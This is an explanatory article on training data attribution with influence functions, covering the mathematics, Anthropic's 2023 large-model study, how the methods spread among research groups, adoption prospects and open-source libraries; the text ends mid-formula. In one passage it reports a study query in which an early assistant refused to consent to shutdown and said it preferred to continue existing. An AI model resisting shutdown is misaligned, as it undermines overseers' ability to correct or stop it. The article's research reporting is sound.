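# How academic and open research groups took up influence functions for language models after 2023

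## What influence functions estimate, and what the 2023 language-model study showed

Training data attribution estimates how much each example in a model's training data contributed to something the trained model does. A language model learns from a huge collection of text. Training adjusts its parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to lower a loss, which measures how badly the model predicts each next token (a word or a piece of one). Nobody can tell just by looking at the trained parameters which documents a given fact or habit came from. Researchers would like to know so that they can find mislabelled or poisoned data, settle who should be paid for the text, or tell whether a model copied an answer or worked it out.

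Influence functions are one way to make the estimate. Statisticians developed them in the 1970s to check whether single data points had an outsized effect on an analysis, and *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) brought them into machine learning. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) applied them to language models of up to 52 billion parameters. The largest earlier case was a vision model with 300 million parameters. The 2023 team came from the AI company Anthropic and the University of Toronto, and its models and data stayed inside the company. Universities, non-profits and other laboratories have since built their own versions, many for models and data that anyone can download.

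### From retraining to a formula

Influence functions estimate what *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) describes as the change in a model's prediction if someone altered or removed one training example. The direct way to measure the effect of removal is to delete the example, retrain the model and compare the results. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) counts n + 1 training runs to do this for a dataset of n examples, one with all the data and one without each example in turn. This is impractical for large language models, which can cost millions of dollars to pretrain. Influence functions instead use a derivative. They estimate how fast the output changes as one example's weight changes slightly, and extrapolate to the effect of removing it.

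Write $L(z,\theta)$ for the loss on example $z$ when the parameters are $\theta$, and $J(\theta)$ for the average loss over all $N$ training examples. Now give one example, $z_m$, a little extra weight $\epsilon$:

$$\theta^\star(\epsilon)=\arg\min_\theta\; J(\theta)+\epsilon\,L(z_m,\theta)$$

Setting $\epsilon$ to zero gives the ordinary trained model. Setting it to $1/N$ adds a second copy of the example, and $-1/N$ deletes it. At a minimum the gradient (the vector of slopes) is zero, and this holds for every value of $\epsilon$:

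$$\nabla J(\theta^\star(\epsilon))+\epsilon\,\nabla L(z_m,\theta^\star(\epsilon))=0$$

Differentiate both sides with respect to $\epsilon$, then set $\epsilon$ to zero. The Hessian $H$ appears, which is the matrix of second derivatives of $J$ and describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction:

$$H\,\frac{d\theta^\star}{d\epsilon}+\nabla L(z_m,\theta^\star)=0 \quad\text{so}\quad \frac{d\theta^\star}{d\epsilon}=-H^{-1}\nabla L(z_m,\theta^\star)$$

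That gives the movement of the parameters, which is hard to interpret. What people want is the effect on a query: some output or behaviour, usually expressed as a loss or a log-probability, that they hope to trace back to the data. If $f(\theta)$ measures the query, the chain rule gives the influence of $z_m$ on it:

$$I_f(z_m)=-\nabla f(\theta^\star)^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z_m,\theta^\star)$$

So the influence is the query gradient times the inverse Hessian times the training gradient, with a minus sign.

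As an example, a model with one parameter $\theta$ predicts $\theta x$ for an input $x$. Its loss is half the squared error, and its training points $(x,y)$ are (1, 1), (1, 5), (2, 3) and (2, 4). The best $\theta$ is 2, and the Hessian is the average of $x^2$, which is 2.5. An influence function can estimate how the prediction at $x=3$, currently 6, would change without the point (1, 5). The training gradient at that point is −3 and the query gradient is 3, so the influence is $-3\times\tfrac{1}{2.5}\times(-3)=3.6$. Deleting the point corresponds to multiplying the influence by −1/4, which gives a predicted change of −0.9, from 6 to 5.1. Refitting the model on the other three points gives 5.0. The estimate is slightly off because the formula uses a tangent line to approximate a curve, and deleting a quarter of the data is a big step along that line. Deleting one point out of a million would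 be a tiny step.

The Hessian can change how training examples rank when a model has billions of parameters, whereas with a single parameter it only rescales their scores. Without the Hessian, the score is the dot product of two gradients, which measures whether the training example and the query push the parameters in the same direction. The inverse Hessian gives less weight to directions in which the rest of the data already constrain the parameters tightly, and more weight to directions in which they constrain them loosely.

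### Why the formula misses retraining in neural networks

The derivation assumes that the loss has a single optimum, that training reached it, and that the Hessian is invertible there. Logistic regression with a penalty on large weights meets these conditions, but neural networks generally don't. They often have more parameters than the data can determine, so many settings fit equally well, and the Hessian can't be inverted because the loss is flat in some directions. Developers also stop training early, to save money or avoid overfitting, at a point where the gradient isn't zero and some of the curvature may be negative.

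In practice, people replace $H$ with the Gauss-Newton Hessian $G$, which treats the model's outputs as linear in the parameters near the trained values and therefore never has negative curvature. They then add a small constant $\lambda$ to its diagonal to make it invertible, which is called damping. In the one-parameter model, damping of 0.5 increases the 2.5 to 3 and shrinks the predicted change from −0.9 to −0.75.

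In *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (2022), Bae, Ng and colleagues at Toronto split the mismatch between the patched formula and leave-one-out retraining into five parts. The warm-start gap arises because retraining starts afresh and may land in a different minimum, while the formula only describes the neighbourhood of the current one. The proximity gap arises because damping acts as a penalty on moving away from the trained parameters. The non-convergence gap arises because retraining to convergence continues a training run that had stopped short of it. The other two parts are true errors, which come from the tangent-line approximation and the inexact inversion of the Hessian. In every task they tried, the three gaps outweighed the two errors. For a small two-layer version of the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, the non-convergence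 gap was the largest.

The one-parameter model shows that gap. Suppose training stopped at $\theta=1.8$, where the prediction at $x=3$ is 5.4. Deleting (1, 5) and training to the end lowers the prediction to 5.0, a change of −0.4. But the extra training alone would have raised the prediction to 6, so removing the point lowers it by 1. The formula, computed at $\theta=1.8$, gives −0.96, which is far from the retraining result of −0.4 but close to the effect of interest, the −1 due to removing the point.

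Bae and colleagues gave a name to the quantity that the formula does track, the proximal Bregman response function, or PBRF. It is the answer to a modified training problem that starts from the trained parameters $\theta^s$, converged or not:

$$\theta^s(\epsilon)=\arg\min_\theta\;\frac1N\sum_{i} D_i(\theta,\theta^s)+\epsilon\,L(z_m,\theta)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta-\theta^s\rVert^2$$

The term $D_i$ is a Bregman divergence, which measures how far the model's output on example $i$ has moved from its earlier value. For squared error, it is half the squared difference between the new and old outputs. The middle term raises or lowers the weight of the chosen example, and the last is the damping penalty. Together, the terms change the loss on the chosen example while disturbing the other predictions and the parameters as little as possible. Applying the derivation above to this objective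 gives $-(G+\lambda I)^{-1}\nabla L(z_m,\theta^s)$, the patched formula. *Steering by Influence* (2026) therefore treats that formula as the exact influence for the PBRF. In the one-parameter model stopped at 1.8, the PBRF without damping gives a change of −1.07, while the formula gives −0.96.

The Toronto group then deleted 20 random training examples, one at a time, and compared the predicted changes in test loss with three versions of the truth. These are the Pearson correlations for networks that classify handwritten digits:

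| Network | Retraining from scratch | Retraining from the trained weights | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

Twenty deletions are few, so we can safely conclude only that the retraining columns show no consistent relationship. The PBRF column does show agreement, although LeNet's rank correlation was only 0.52, which suggests that a few large effects account for much of it.

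In the discussion under the LessWrong post *Influence functions why what and how*, readers reasonably asked whether the PBRF is worth knowing. Someone trying to interpret a model wants to know if it relied on a training example, and retraining without the example seems to be the way to test that. The reply was that a local estimate still gives useful information about generalisation, but an estimate made around the final weights will miss an abrupt change that some data set off midway through training. A commenter on another LessWrong post, *If influence functions are not approximating leave one out*, objected that learning an example and later unlearning it is different from never having trained on it. Bae and colleagues argued that the PBRF is adequate for tasks such as finding mislabelled examples, which don't depend on exact retraining results.

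The reinterpretation has remained in use. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, reports that the original formula performs poorly in practice and presents the PBRF as a classical fix. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) offers another reading. Without assuming a convex loss, it derives influence functions as a limit of unrolling, which computes an example's effect by differentiating back through the actual steps of training.

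### Making the Hessian small enough to invert

The Hessian of a model with 52 billion parameters has 52 billion rows and as many columns, which is too large for any computer to store. Earlier work avoided storing it by using iterative solvers such as LiSSA, which approximate the product of the inverse Hessian and a gradient over many steps. Each step takes at least as much computation as a gradient, an accurate answer often takes thousands of steps, and the whole procedure must be repeated for every query.

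Grosse and colleagues instead used EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature), which builds a compact approximation of $G$ that takes little compute to invert. It first treats the layers as independent, which leaves one block of the matrix per layer. In a layer with $M$ inputs and $P$ outputs, the gradient for a single token is the product of two vectors, the incoming activations and the gradient at the layer's output. K-FAC, the older method that EK-FAC builds on, treats these vectors as statistically independent. The block then factors into an $M\times M$ matrix for the inputs and a $P\times P$ matrix for the output gradients, so inverting the block only requires inverting those two matrices.

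A layer with 1,000 inputs and 4,000 outputs has 4 million weights, so its full block has 16 trillion entries, while the two factors together have 17 million.

The eigenvalue correction removes part of the error introduced by the independence assumption. EK-FAC keeps the directions (eigenvectors) implied by the two factors, but remeasures the curvature along each direction using actual gradients for predictions sampled from the model. This adds 4 million numbers for the layer above. Damping then only requires adding $\lambda$ to each measured curvature. Grosse and colleagues set $\lambda$ to a tenth of each layer's average curvature.

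Language models complicate the calculation because the gradient for a passage is a sum over its tokens, which are correlated. The team fitted the two factors as if tokens were independent, then measured the curvatures with whole-passage gradients. They also restricted the calculation to the multilayer perceptron layers, which process each token separately and hold most of a transformer's parameters, and treated the attention layers as fixed. For the largest model, they split each factor into two blocks to save memory.

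The team checked its estimates against the PBRF as ground truth, using small standard datasets and a language model with 810 million parameters. EK-FAC matched LiSSA's accuracy and was orders of magnitude faster across several queries. Both were more accurate than the plain gradient dot product. In a talk that December, *Studying LLM Generalization through Influence Functions*, Grosse (2023) said the team had first thought of EK-FAC as a naive baseline. As the paper acknowledges, the check measures only how well the approximation matches the PBRF, not how well the PBRF matches real training.

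### What Grosse and colleagues found in 2023

Once the team had dealt with the Hessian, computing the training gradients became the bottleneck. Scoring a whole corpus against one query takes about as much computation as pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from general text. The team first tried filtering the corpus with TF-IDF, a search technique that ranks documents by the words they share with a query and gives rare words more weight. They used a variant of BM25, a standard TF-IDF score, to pick 10,000 candidates per query. But this filter discards the interesting passages, which resemble the query in ideas but not in wording. Grosse called the approach unworkable in the talk.

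In their second answer, query batching, the team computed each training gradient once and used it for many queries, since it doesn't depend on the query. Storing many query gradients takes a lot of memory because each is as large as the model. The team therefore multiplied each query gradient by the inverse Hessian and compressed the result into low-rank matrices (rank 32), with negligible error. They ran about 50 queries at a time and could scan at least 10 million unfiltered passages of 512 tokens each, or roughly 5 billion tokens, which is still only a fraction of the pretraining data.

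The 2023 study applied influence functions to four models, with 810 million, 6.4 billion, 22 billion and 52 billion parameters. The most consistent finding was that influential passages became more abstract as models grew. In one query, an early Anthropic assistant refused to consent to being shut down and said it would prefer to continue existing. For the smallest model, the 20 most influential passages shared short strings with the query, such as "continue existing", but otherwise had little to do with it. For the largest, the top passage was a science-fiction scene in which a crew prepares to leave the computer Hal behind, and the next described a man close to death in a desert. For a word problem about selling hair clips, the passages also became more abstract, from a legal text about the clips that hold up an elevator for the smallest model to worked mathematical problems for the largest.

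The effect also appeared across languages. The team took the ten most influential English passages for the shutdown query and measured their influence on Korean and Turkish translations of the query. The passages had almost no influence on the translations in the smallest model, but in the largest, according to Grosse's talk, their influence was as strong as in English.

These examples warrant some caution because the team selected them. It excluded passages whose influence came from only a handful of tokens, without knowing whether those were errors or real effects, and in a few cases showed the second, third or fourth result because it was more interesting. However, crowdworkers who were given the queries and top passages, but told nothing about the experiment, judged most of the passages relevant, although relevance does not establish a causal effect.

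Influence was also spread across many passages. An influence of 1 means that one more copy of a passage would raise the log-probability of the response by 1, making it about 2.7 times as likely. For the eight queries plotted for the 52-billion-parameter model, no passage had an influence as high as 1. The distribution still had a heavy tail. In the 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1 percent of passages accounted for between 12 and 52 percent of the total positive influence, depending on the query. Anthropic's summary of the study, *Tracing model outputs to the training data*, concludes that the model doesn't appear to recite individual training examples. The method can detect recitation when it happens, since the top results for six queries built on famous quotations contained those quotations.

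The finding about word order was the easiest for outsiders to test. The team invented a fact, that the first President of the Republic of Astrobia was Zorald Pfaff, and measured how much various made-up training sentences would help a model complete it. Rewording a sentence hardly changed its influence as long as the name came last. When the name came first ("Zorald Pfaff was the first President..."), influence dropped sharply to no more than that of the name alone, so the relation contributed almost nothing. Order also mattered in translation. A passage of English sentences followed by their Mandarin translations had an influence of 0.116 on an English-to-Mandarin query. Swapping the order cut this to 0.030, close to the 0.020 of the Mandarin text alone.

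These predictions about training were made without training any model. Grosse reported in the talk that another group had since fine-tuned GPT-3 on facts stated in one order and found it no better than chance at the reverse, an effect they called the reversal curse. The result matters because influence functions had little other outside validation. *If influence functions are not approximating leave one out* had criticised that validation for hardly going beyond plausible-looking lists and the detection of mislabelled digits, and the reversal result was later added as an exception.

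### What outsiders could not repeat

Nobody outside Anthropic could rerun the study. The four models were the company's own research models, the passages came from its pretraining data, and the code ran on its internal infrastructure. The equations were public, and *Influence functions why what and how* implemented them, but tested the code only on a digit classifier and a two-layer transformer that predicted the next character. Kronfluence, an open library, later made EK-FAC available to everyone, but a reader who doubted the Hal passage still couldn't check it without the model weights and pretraining data.

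The study also left out fine-tuning, the further training that turns a pretrained model into an assistant. Grosse and colleagues expected it to be harder to analyse because the final parameters depend heavily on tendencies of the optimizer that the formula ignores. But low-rank adaptation (LoRA) makes fine-tuning the natural setting for groups with modest budgets. LoRA keeps the original weights fixed and, for each chosen weight matrix, trains two thin matrices whose product is added to it. For the 1,000-by-4,000 layer above, a rank-8 LoRA adapter has 40,000 trainable numbers instead of 4 million, so each example's gradient for that layer has only 40,000 entries.

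### Three yardsticks: leave-one-out, LDS and TSLOO

Researchers who develop a faster or better method need something to test it against. The most literal test is leave-one-out retraining, which means training the model again without one example and measuring how its output on the query changes. It is also the oldest test, going back to Cook and Weisberg's work on regression. Besides requiring a lot of computation, it is noisy. Two runs on identical data produce different models if the starting weights or the order of the data differ, and the effect of one example among millions can easily be too small to distinguish from that variation.

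The linear datamodeling score (LDS), defined in *TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023), gets a stronger signal by removing many examples at once. Researchers draw random subsets of the training data, each containing, for example, half of it. They retrain a model on each subset and record its output on a query. They then predict each output by adding up the attribution scores of the examples in the subset. The LDS is the rank correlation between the predicted and actual outputs, averaged over many queries. A score of 1 means the attribution method ranked the retrained models' outputs correctly, and a score near 0 means its ranking was no better than chance.

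Park and colleagues estimated that 100 to 500 retrained models are enough. To reduce noise, Bae, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation*, retrained on each of 100 subsets between 5 and 100 times and averaged the outputs. This much retraining is feasible for small models but not for one with 52 billion parameters. The score also measures only whether effects are in the right order, not how large they are, and it assumes that the effects of single examples add up.

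Both tests ignore the order of the training data. Language models are often trained on each document only once, and the point in training at which this happens can matter. Trajectory-specific leave-one-out (TSLOO) accounts for this. *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2024) formalised it from an idea that Hara and colleagues published in 2019. The training run is repeated with the same starting weights and the same batches in the same order, except that one example is left out of one step. TSLOO is the final loss on the query in the repeated run minus the final loss in the original run.

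If the same document appears early and late in training, the influence formula gives both copies the same score, because it uses only the final model. Trajectory-specific leave-one-out (TSLOO) can give them different scores. Wang and colleagues give the example of an early document on quantum computing, whose effect fades if many similar documents follow and lasts if few do.

Measuring TSLOO exactly requires rerunning training from the altered step onward. A checkpoint, a copy of the parameters saved during training, shortens the job because the replay can start from the last one before that step, provided that the optimizer state and data order are also available. Checkpoints also allow estimates that take less compute. SOURCE, which Bae, Lin and colleagues introduced in 2024, used six checkpoints instead of a record of every step.

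## The record of people, papers and funding: how the methods moved between groups

The 2023 study had seventeen authors, and the first three, Roger Grosse, Juhan Bae and Cem Anil, led it jointly. All three came from the University of Toronto, where Grosse was a professor and Bae and Anil were his doctoral students. In his talk that December, Grosse described himself as a visiting researcher at Anthropic and said both students had worked there with him. He also said that the study relied heavily on Bae's PhD research and that Nelson Elhage had built the core infrastructure.

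University researchers brought the mathematics into Anthropic and took much of it back out. Author lists, acknowledgements and personal pages record much of this movement, but they contain much less about why anyone took up the subject. Several groups had done so before the Anthropic study appeared.

### The Toronto group and its present posts

EK-FAC grew out of research on training networks faster. James Martens and Grosse published K-FAC at Toronto in 2015. Thomas George and four colleagues, none of whom worked on the Anthropic study, added the eigenvalue correction in 2018. According to the computer-science bibliography dblp, Juhan Bae's first paper with Grosse, on an eigenvalue-corrected training method, came out that November. Their paper on the PBRF followed in 2022. The 2023 study's lead authors therefore already knew both the approximation and the theory behind it.

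According to his University of Toronto page, Grosse is both an associate professor of computer science and a member of Anthropic's Alignment Science team, where his work "focuses on training data attribution".

Anil stayed at Anthropic too. An undated University of Toronto page describes him as a research scientist on the same team who had recently finished a PhD under Grosse and Geoffrey Hinton. The only paper on training data attribution that the page lists is the 2023 study. His other papers from that period deal with jailbreaks, models trained to deceive, and tests for sabotage.

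Bae's current affiliation is less clear. The most recent one on his papers is Toronto, in *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, September 2025). His dblp page, last updated in February 2026, lists no later papers.

### Where Bae's collaborations led

Bae accounts for most of the visible links between the Anthropic study and other groups. Between May 2024 and September 2025, he co-wrote eight papers on attribution, only three of them with Grosse. One of the eight was the SOURCE paper, which Bae and Grosse wrote with Wu Lin and Jonathan Lorraine in Toronto. Neither Bae nor Grosse was the lead author of the other seven.

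The methods moved first to Carnegie Mellon University. In *What is Your Data Worth to GPT?*, Choe, Ahn and colleagues (2024) introduced LoGra, a more efficient way to compress gradients. Ten of the fourteen authors were at Carnegie Mellon, and a note on the first page lists Bae as one of three main contributors after the lead author, Sang Keun Choe. The SOURCE paper came out in the same month, May 2024, and in it Bae and colleagues thank Choe for comments, so each team evidently knew what the other was doing.

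Choe also learned the subject from outside Toronto. A personal page from the last year of Choe's doctorate lists a software library for multilevel optimization and a paper on meta-learning, two areas in which researchers often differentiate through one training process to improve another. The LoGra paper builds on two earlier projection methods, TRAK from MIT and Arnoldi influence functions from Google. Its authors thank Yongchan Kwon, first author of the Stanford paper on DataInf.

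The Cambridge collaboration goes back even further, to work outside attribution. In October 2024, Bruno Mlodozeniec, Runa Eschenhagen, Bae and three others posted a paper that applied influence functions to diffusion models, which generate images. But Bae and Eschenhagen had already co-authored a benchmark of training algorithms in June 2023, two months before the Anthropic study appeared. Eschenhagen had also published an extension of K-FAC to modern architectures with Alexander Immer and Richard Turner, who both worked on the diffusion paper. It seems likely that these people met through optimization research, and that the Cambridge side already knew the curvature methods well.

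In November 2024, Laura Ruis, Maximilian Mozes, Bae and colleagues, mainly from University College London and the AI company Cohere, posted a study of how pretraining data contributes to reasoning. In June 2025, Bae joined Zachary Coalson, Nicholas Carlini and Sanghyun Hong on IF-Guide, which uses influence functions to make models less toxic. The September 2025 paper came from a group at the University of Illinois that had already built its own attribution library. One of the eight, *Training Data Attribution (TDA)* (Cheng, Bae and colleagues, 2024), is a report on whether anyone would adopt these methods, rather than a research paper.

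People also moved into the Toronto group. Andrew Wang, whom Bae and colleagues had thanked in the SOURCE paper, led a Toronto paper on better inverse-Hessian calculations in July 2025. Its second author, Elisa Nguyen, brought an existing interest in training data attribution to the group, having published a Bayesian treatment of it with Minjoon Seo and Seong Joon Oh in 2023.

### Mentoring, a move to Toronto, and money

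Grosse also trains people outside the university through MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers to AI safety research with experienced mentors. The MATS page for applicants, *Roger Grosse*, lists projects on improving influence functions and on using them to study alignment. One suggested topic is emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model misbehave more widely. Another is out-of-context reasoning, in which a model draws conclusions from facts scattered through its training data. Fellows meet with him for one or two hours a week and can start on a ready-made project. The page doesn't list former fellows or their papers, so it gives little evidence of what the projects produced.

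Lev McKinney's career looks like a clearer case of transfer. McKinney was a research engineer at FAR.AI, a non-profit AI safety laboratory, and then went to the University of Toronto, according to the FAR.AI profile page *Lev McKinney*. At FAR.AI, McKinney worked on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, and co-wrote a paper on it in March 2023. By May 2024 McKinney was giving the Toronto authors feedback on SOURCE. In February 2026 FAR.AI published its own attribution paper, *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026), with McKinney as one of nine authors.

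McKinney may well have brought influence functions from Toronto to FAR.AI, but the expertise could also have come through EleutherAI, a non-profit that does open AI research and has its own attribution library, Bergson. Goncalo Paulo and Louis Jaburi, who co-authored *Concept Influence* with McKinney, have both worked with EleutherAI. Someone at FAR.AI could also have learned the methods from a published paper.

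Both groups received money from Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that supports AI safety research. In the SOURCE paper, Bae and colleagues say that Open Philanthropy and the foundation Good Ventures funded Bae. In *MAGIC* (2025), Ilyas and Engstrom, who worked at MIT, acknowledge Open Philanthropy and two grants from the US National Science Foundation. Neither paper gives the amount or purpose of the Open Philanthropy money, and both groups had published on attribution by 2022. The shared funder could have encouraged both lines of work without passing any idea between them.

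The rest of the funding came from governments, companies and nonprofits. Ontario, the Canadian government and the corporate sponsors of Toronto's Vector Institute provided resources for SOURCE. Schmidt Sciences' *Fellows Community* lists Grosse as a 2024 senior fellow for work on alignment. The Future of Life Foundation, which focuses on large-scale risks from AI, commissioned the research behind the report by Cheng and colleagues.

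### Groups that started elsewhere

MIT had the most continuous independent line of work. Andrew Ilyas, Sung Min Park, Logan Engstrom, Guillaume Leclerc and Aleksander Madry published *Datamodels* in 2022, which predicted a model's outputs from its training set by retraining many times. All but Engstrom were also among TRAK's five authors in March 2023. Engstrom and Ilyas then worked with Madry and others on differentiating through the whole of training, and MAGIC applies that technique to attribution. Ilyas had moved to Stanford's statistics department by the time MAGIC came out, but according to a footnote, both authors did the work at MIT. None of these papers has a Toronto or Anthropic co-author.

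Google's work in this area goes back to at least 2020, when Garima Pruthi, Frederick Liu and two colleagues published TracIn, which estimates influence from gradients at saved checkpoints. Liu also worked with Tolga Bolukbasi, Ian Tenney and Kelvin Guu on a 2022 paper about tracing a language model's factual knowledge back to its training data. Bolukbasi, Tenney and Guu then worked on Simfluence (March 2023), which simulates the effect of training examples. Bolukbasi and Tenney later worked on TrackStar (2024), Google's attempt to trace facts through a pretraining corpus.

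At Stanford, DataInf came out of research on the economic value of individual data points. In a 2019 paper, Amirata Ghorbani and James Zou proposed valuing data with the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff. Kwon and Zou published a variant in 2021, and both then worked on DataInf, which was posted in October 2023, two months after the Anthropic study. That is enough time to add a comparison to a paper but rather short for starting a project from nothing, and the earlier papers are enough to explain the group's interest.

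The Illinois group arrived later. It released its library, *dattri*, in October 2024, with benchmarks for comparing attribution methods. Its leader, Jiaqi Ma, also worked with researchers at Carnegie Mellon and Michigan on *DATE-LM* (Jiao, Pan and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for language models. *A Survey of Data Attribution* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the field that September, with 28 authors from ten universities, not including Toronto. Bae's paper with Ma's group appeared the same month. Illinois already had a library, a benchmark and many collaborators by then, so the joint paper seems more like a collaboration between two established groups than the beginning of a new one.

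EleutherAI's Bergson also came after the 2023 study. Judging by the dates alone, Illinois and EleutherAI could each have been reacting to Anthropic's work, to TRAK or to the general growth of language models.

### Did the 2023 study start the wave?

The Anthropic study may have prompted the academic work that followed, or it may have been part of a trend that had already begun and became the most visible part of it because of its size and striking examples.

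The dates favour the second reading. TracIn had been out for three years when the Anthropic study appeared in August 2023, and Google researchers had already applied attribution to language models. TRAK and Simfluence came out five months before the study, too early for it to have prompted either. MIT, Google and Stanford had all published in the area and very likely would have continued this work without it.

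The growth had other causes. *Towards User-Focused Research in Training Data Attribution for Human-Centered Explainable AI* (2024) links it first to data-centric AI, the view that developers should put more effort into improving data and less into improving model designs. Large language models and image generators then added to the interest, partly because of worries about copyright and privacy. On this account, the Anthropic study was itself a product of the trend. The explanation is plausible, but it is a short background passage in a paper about users' needs, and it doesn't measure how much any one paper contributed.

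The evidence for the first reading is what other researchers did with EK-FAC afterwards. Choe and colleagues regarded it as the state of the art and the only existing method that would run on their models without running out of memory. Ilyas and Engstrom chose it as one of two baselines for MAGIC. The Cambridge and London papers with Bae follow directly from the Toronto approach, and Bae also wrote the open library Kronfluence. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024), a research agenda, credits both the Anthropic study and TRAK for recent progress on scale. That seems about right, since only one branch of the field depends heavily on the 2023 study.

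The groups also borrowed methods from each other. Bae and colleagues evaluated SOURCE with the linear datamodeling score, which came from MIT, and LoGra adopted gradient projection from work at MIT and Google. MAGIC shares no authors with the Toronto papers, but Ilyas and Engstrom cite a 2020 paper by Jonathan Lorraine, Paul Vicol and David Duvenaud as earlier work on differentiating through optimization. Lorraine later co-wrote SOURCE.

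Shared algorithms and tests are better evidence that methods moved between groups than citations or author lists are. A team that runs another team's algorithm or scores itself on another team's test has certainly taken something from that team. A citation shows only that the authors knew of a paper by the time they finished their own, and they may have added it because a reviewer asked. Co-authorship shows that people were in contact, but a list of fourteen names rarely shows who supplied which idea.

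Affiliations can mislead too. Grosse listed Toronto, the Vector Institute and Anthropic on the SOURCE paper, but only Toronto on the LoGra paper, posted the same month. A count of Anthropic's contributions by affiliation would therefore include SOURCE and miss LoGra. A shared institution can also mean nothing. Grosse took his PhD at MIT, the home of TRAK, but his supervisors there, named in the Vector Institute's *Roger Grosse* as Bill Freeman and Josh Tenenbaum, had no part in TRAK.

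### What the adoption report found

Cheng and colleagues asked whether the companies with the largest models would use any of this research. Of the four authors, all but Bae worked with Convergence Analysis, an organisation that studies risks from AI. They did their own research in June 2024, and the report reached a wider audience in January 2025.

They found that attribution did not seem to be a priority for AI laboratories, largely because nobody had shown that it worked at the scale of a frontier model. Several AI researchers they spoke to hadn't heard about recent advances in making it more efficient. The report doesn't say how many, and Bae had an obvious interest in concluding that his field was underrated. But *Exploring Practitioner Perspectives On Training Data Attribution Explanations* (2023) had already reported something similar from interviews with people who build machine-learning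 systems. The interviewees were generally unaware of attribution and didn't use it even where it would have suited their work.

According to Cheng and colleagues, cost was no longer the decisive obstacle. A laboratory could compress the gradient of each training sequence to 16,384 numbers and store the results, so it would need only one pass over the training data. They estimated that 60 billion sequences would take about one petabyte (a million gigabytes) of storage. That assumes one byte per number, and the more usual two bytes would double it, but a large AI company could afford either. Nobody knew how much accuracy the compression would lose on a very large model, or how to check.

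They expected efficient and accurate attribution on frontier models to take two to five years. Researchers would first need one or two years to show that the compressed methods stayed accurate and to develop better tests. Work inside a leading laboratory would then take at least another year, and possibly two or three. Counting from mid-2024, that means between mid-2026 and mid-2029. Attribution for fine-tuned models would come sooner because there are far fewer training examples to process.

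Companies also have reasons not to offer attribution to the public, because it returns training examples. Competitors could copy their choice of data, some of the data belongs to other people or contains private information, and publishing it would risk lawsuits. A company could avoid this by returning only the titles of sources, or only results from data that is already public. Cheng and colleagues doubted that many companies would do so or that governments would require it. They thought most laboratories would prefer to use attribution privately, to filter their data and improve their models.

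The authors thought attribution was promising for alignment research, perhaps as useful as work on models' internal mechanisms, but warned that better data selection could speed up AI development and so increase risks in the short term.

### Use inside AI companies

If laboratories adopt attribution privately, outsiders may see very little of it, so a shortage of publications is weak evidence that nobody uses it. Some of their research is public. Google produced TrackStar, and Ruis and colleagues studied Cohere's own models. IBM Research has presented work on attribution for people who have only the final model and can't repeat its training. Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier at Microsoft used 3,537 invented encyclopedia articles in *DataDignity* to test methods for finding the document that best supports a model's answer. Finding that document is related to measuring influence but different,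 since a document can support an answer without having had much effect on the model that gave it.

The best evidence that Anthropic is continuing this work is that it employs Grosse, one of the method's main developers, to work on attribution. His job suggests that the company expects some benefit, but it doesn't establish that attribution has changed how Anthropic trains a released model. On his university page, Grosse still lists as a research question how to efficiently find which training examples caused a surprising behaviour.

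## Open-source libraries and their speed and memory tests

Most people outside the large companies use influence functions through a software package. The main packages for language models are Kronfluence, LogIX, dattri, Bergson and dattri-LLM. They largely determine how big a model an ordinary research group can study, which methods it can try, and whether results take minutes or days.

### From a trained model to a list of scores

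A library needs a separate gradient for every training example, but PyTorch, which all five libraries use, adds up the gradients of a whole batch because the optimizer needs only the sum. Most of the libraries get the separate gradients with hooks, which are functions that run whenever a layer does its part of the calculation. The hooks record the layer's inputs and the gradient that arrives at its output, and the library uses both to rebuild each example's gradient.

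The library also has to fit its approximation of the Hessian, which can take more memory than the model. For the 1,000-by-4,000 layer in the earlier example, EK-FAC stores about five times as many numbers as the layer has weights.

The library needs all the training gradients to score the data. It can save them to disk in advance and read them back whenever a new query arrives, or it can use the query batching of the 2023 study, which fixes the queries first, runs through the training data once, and keeps only the scores.

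Saving every gradient is practical only with compression. Choe and colleagues note that one uncompressed gradient for a model with 8 billion parameters takes 16 gigabytes in half precision. Libraries that save gradients therefore shrink each one by gradient projection before writing it. Bergson does this during the backward pass, which computes the gradients, according to its *Gradient Collection* page. Queries can still be slow, and Li, Le and colleagues (2026) report in *LoRIF* that reading compressed gradients from disk takes most of the query time. Streaming avoids these disk reads, but the library must go through the training data again for every new batch of queries.

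Large models also need several GPUs. With distributed data parallelism (DDP), every GPU holds a complete copy of the model and works on different examples, so the model has to fit on one GPU. Fully sharded data parallelism (FSDP) splits the model across the GPUs, so four GPUs can hold a model about four times as large, but they have to exchange data constantly.

### Two ways to hold the same gradient

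Consider a linear layer that turns $N_i$ inputs into $N_o$ outputs, and a passage of $T$ tokens. At token $t$, let $a_t$ be the vector of inputs and $g_t$ the gradient at the outputs. The gradient for the layer's weight matrix $W$ is then

$$\nabla_W L=\sum_{t=1}^{T} g_t\,a_t^\top$$

A library can add up the sum and keep the full matrix, which has $N_iN_o$ entries. Or it can keep the vectors $a_t$ and $g_t$ as they are, which takes $T(N_i+N_o)$ numbers. Both contain exactly the same information. The factors take less space when

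$$T<\frac{N_iN_o}{N_i+N_o}$$

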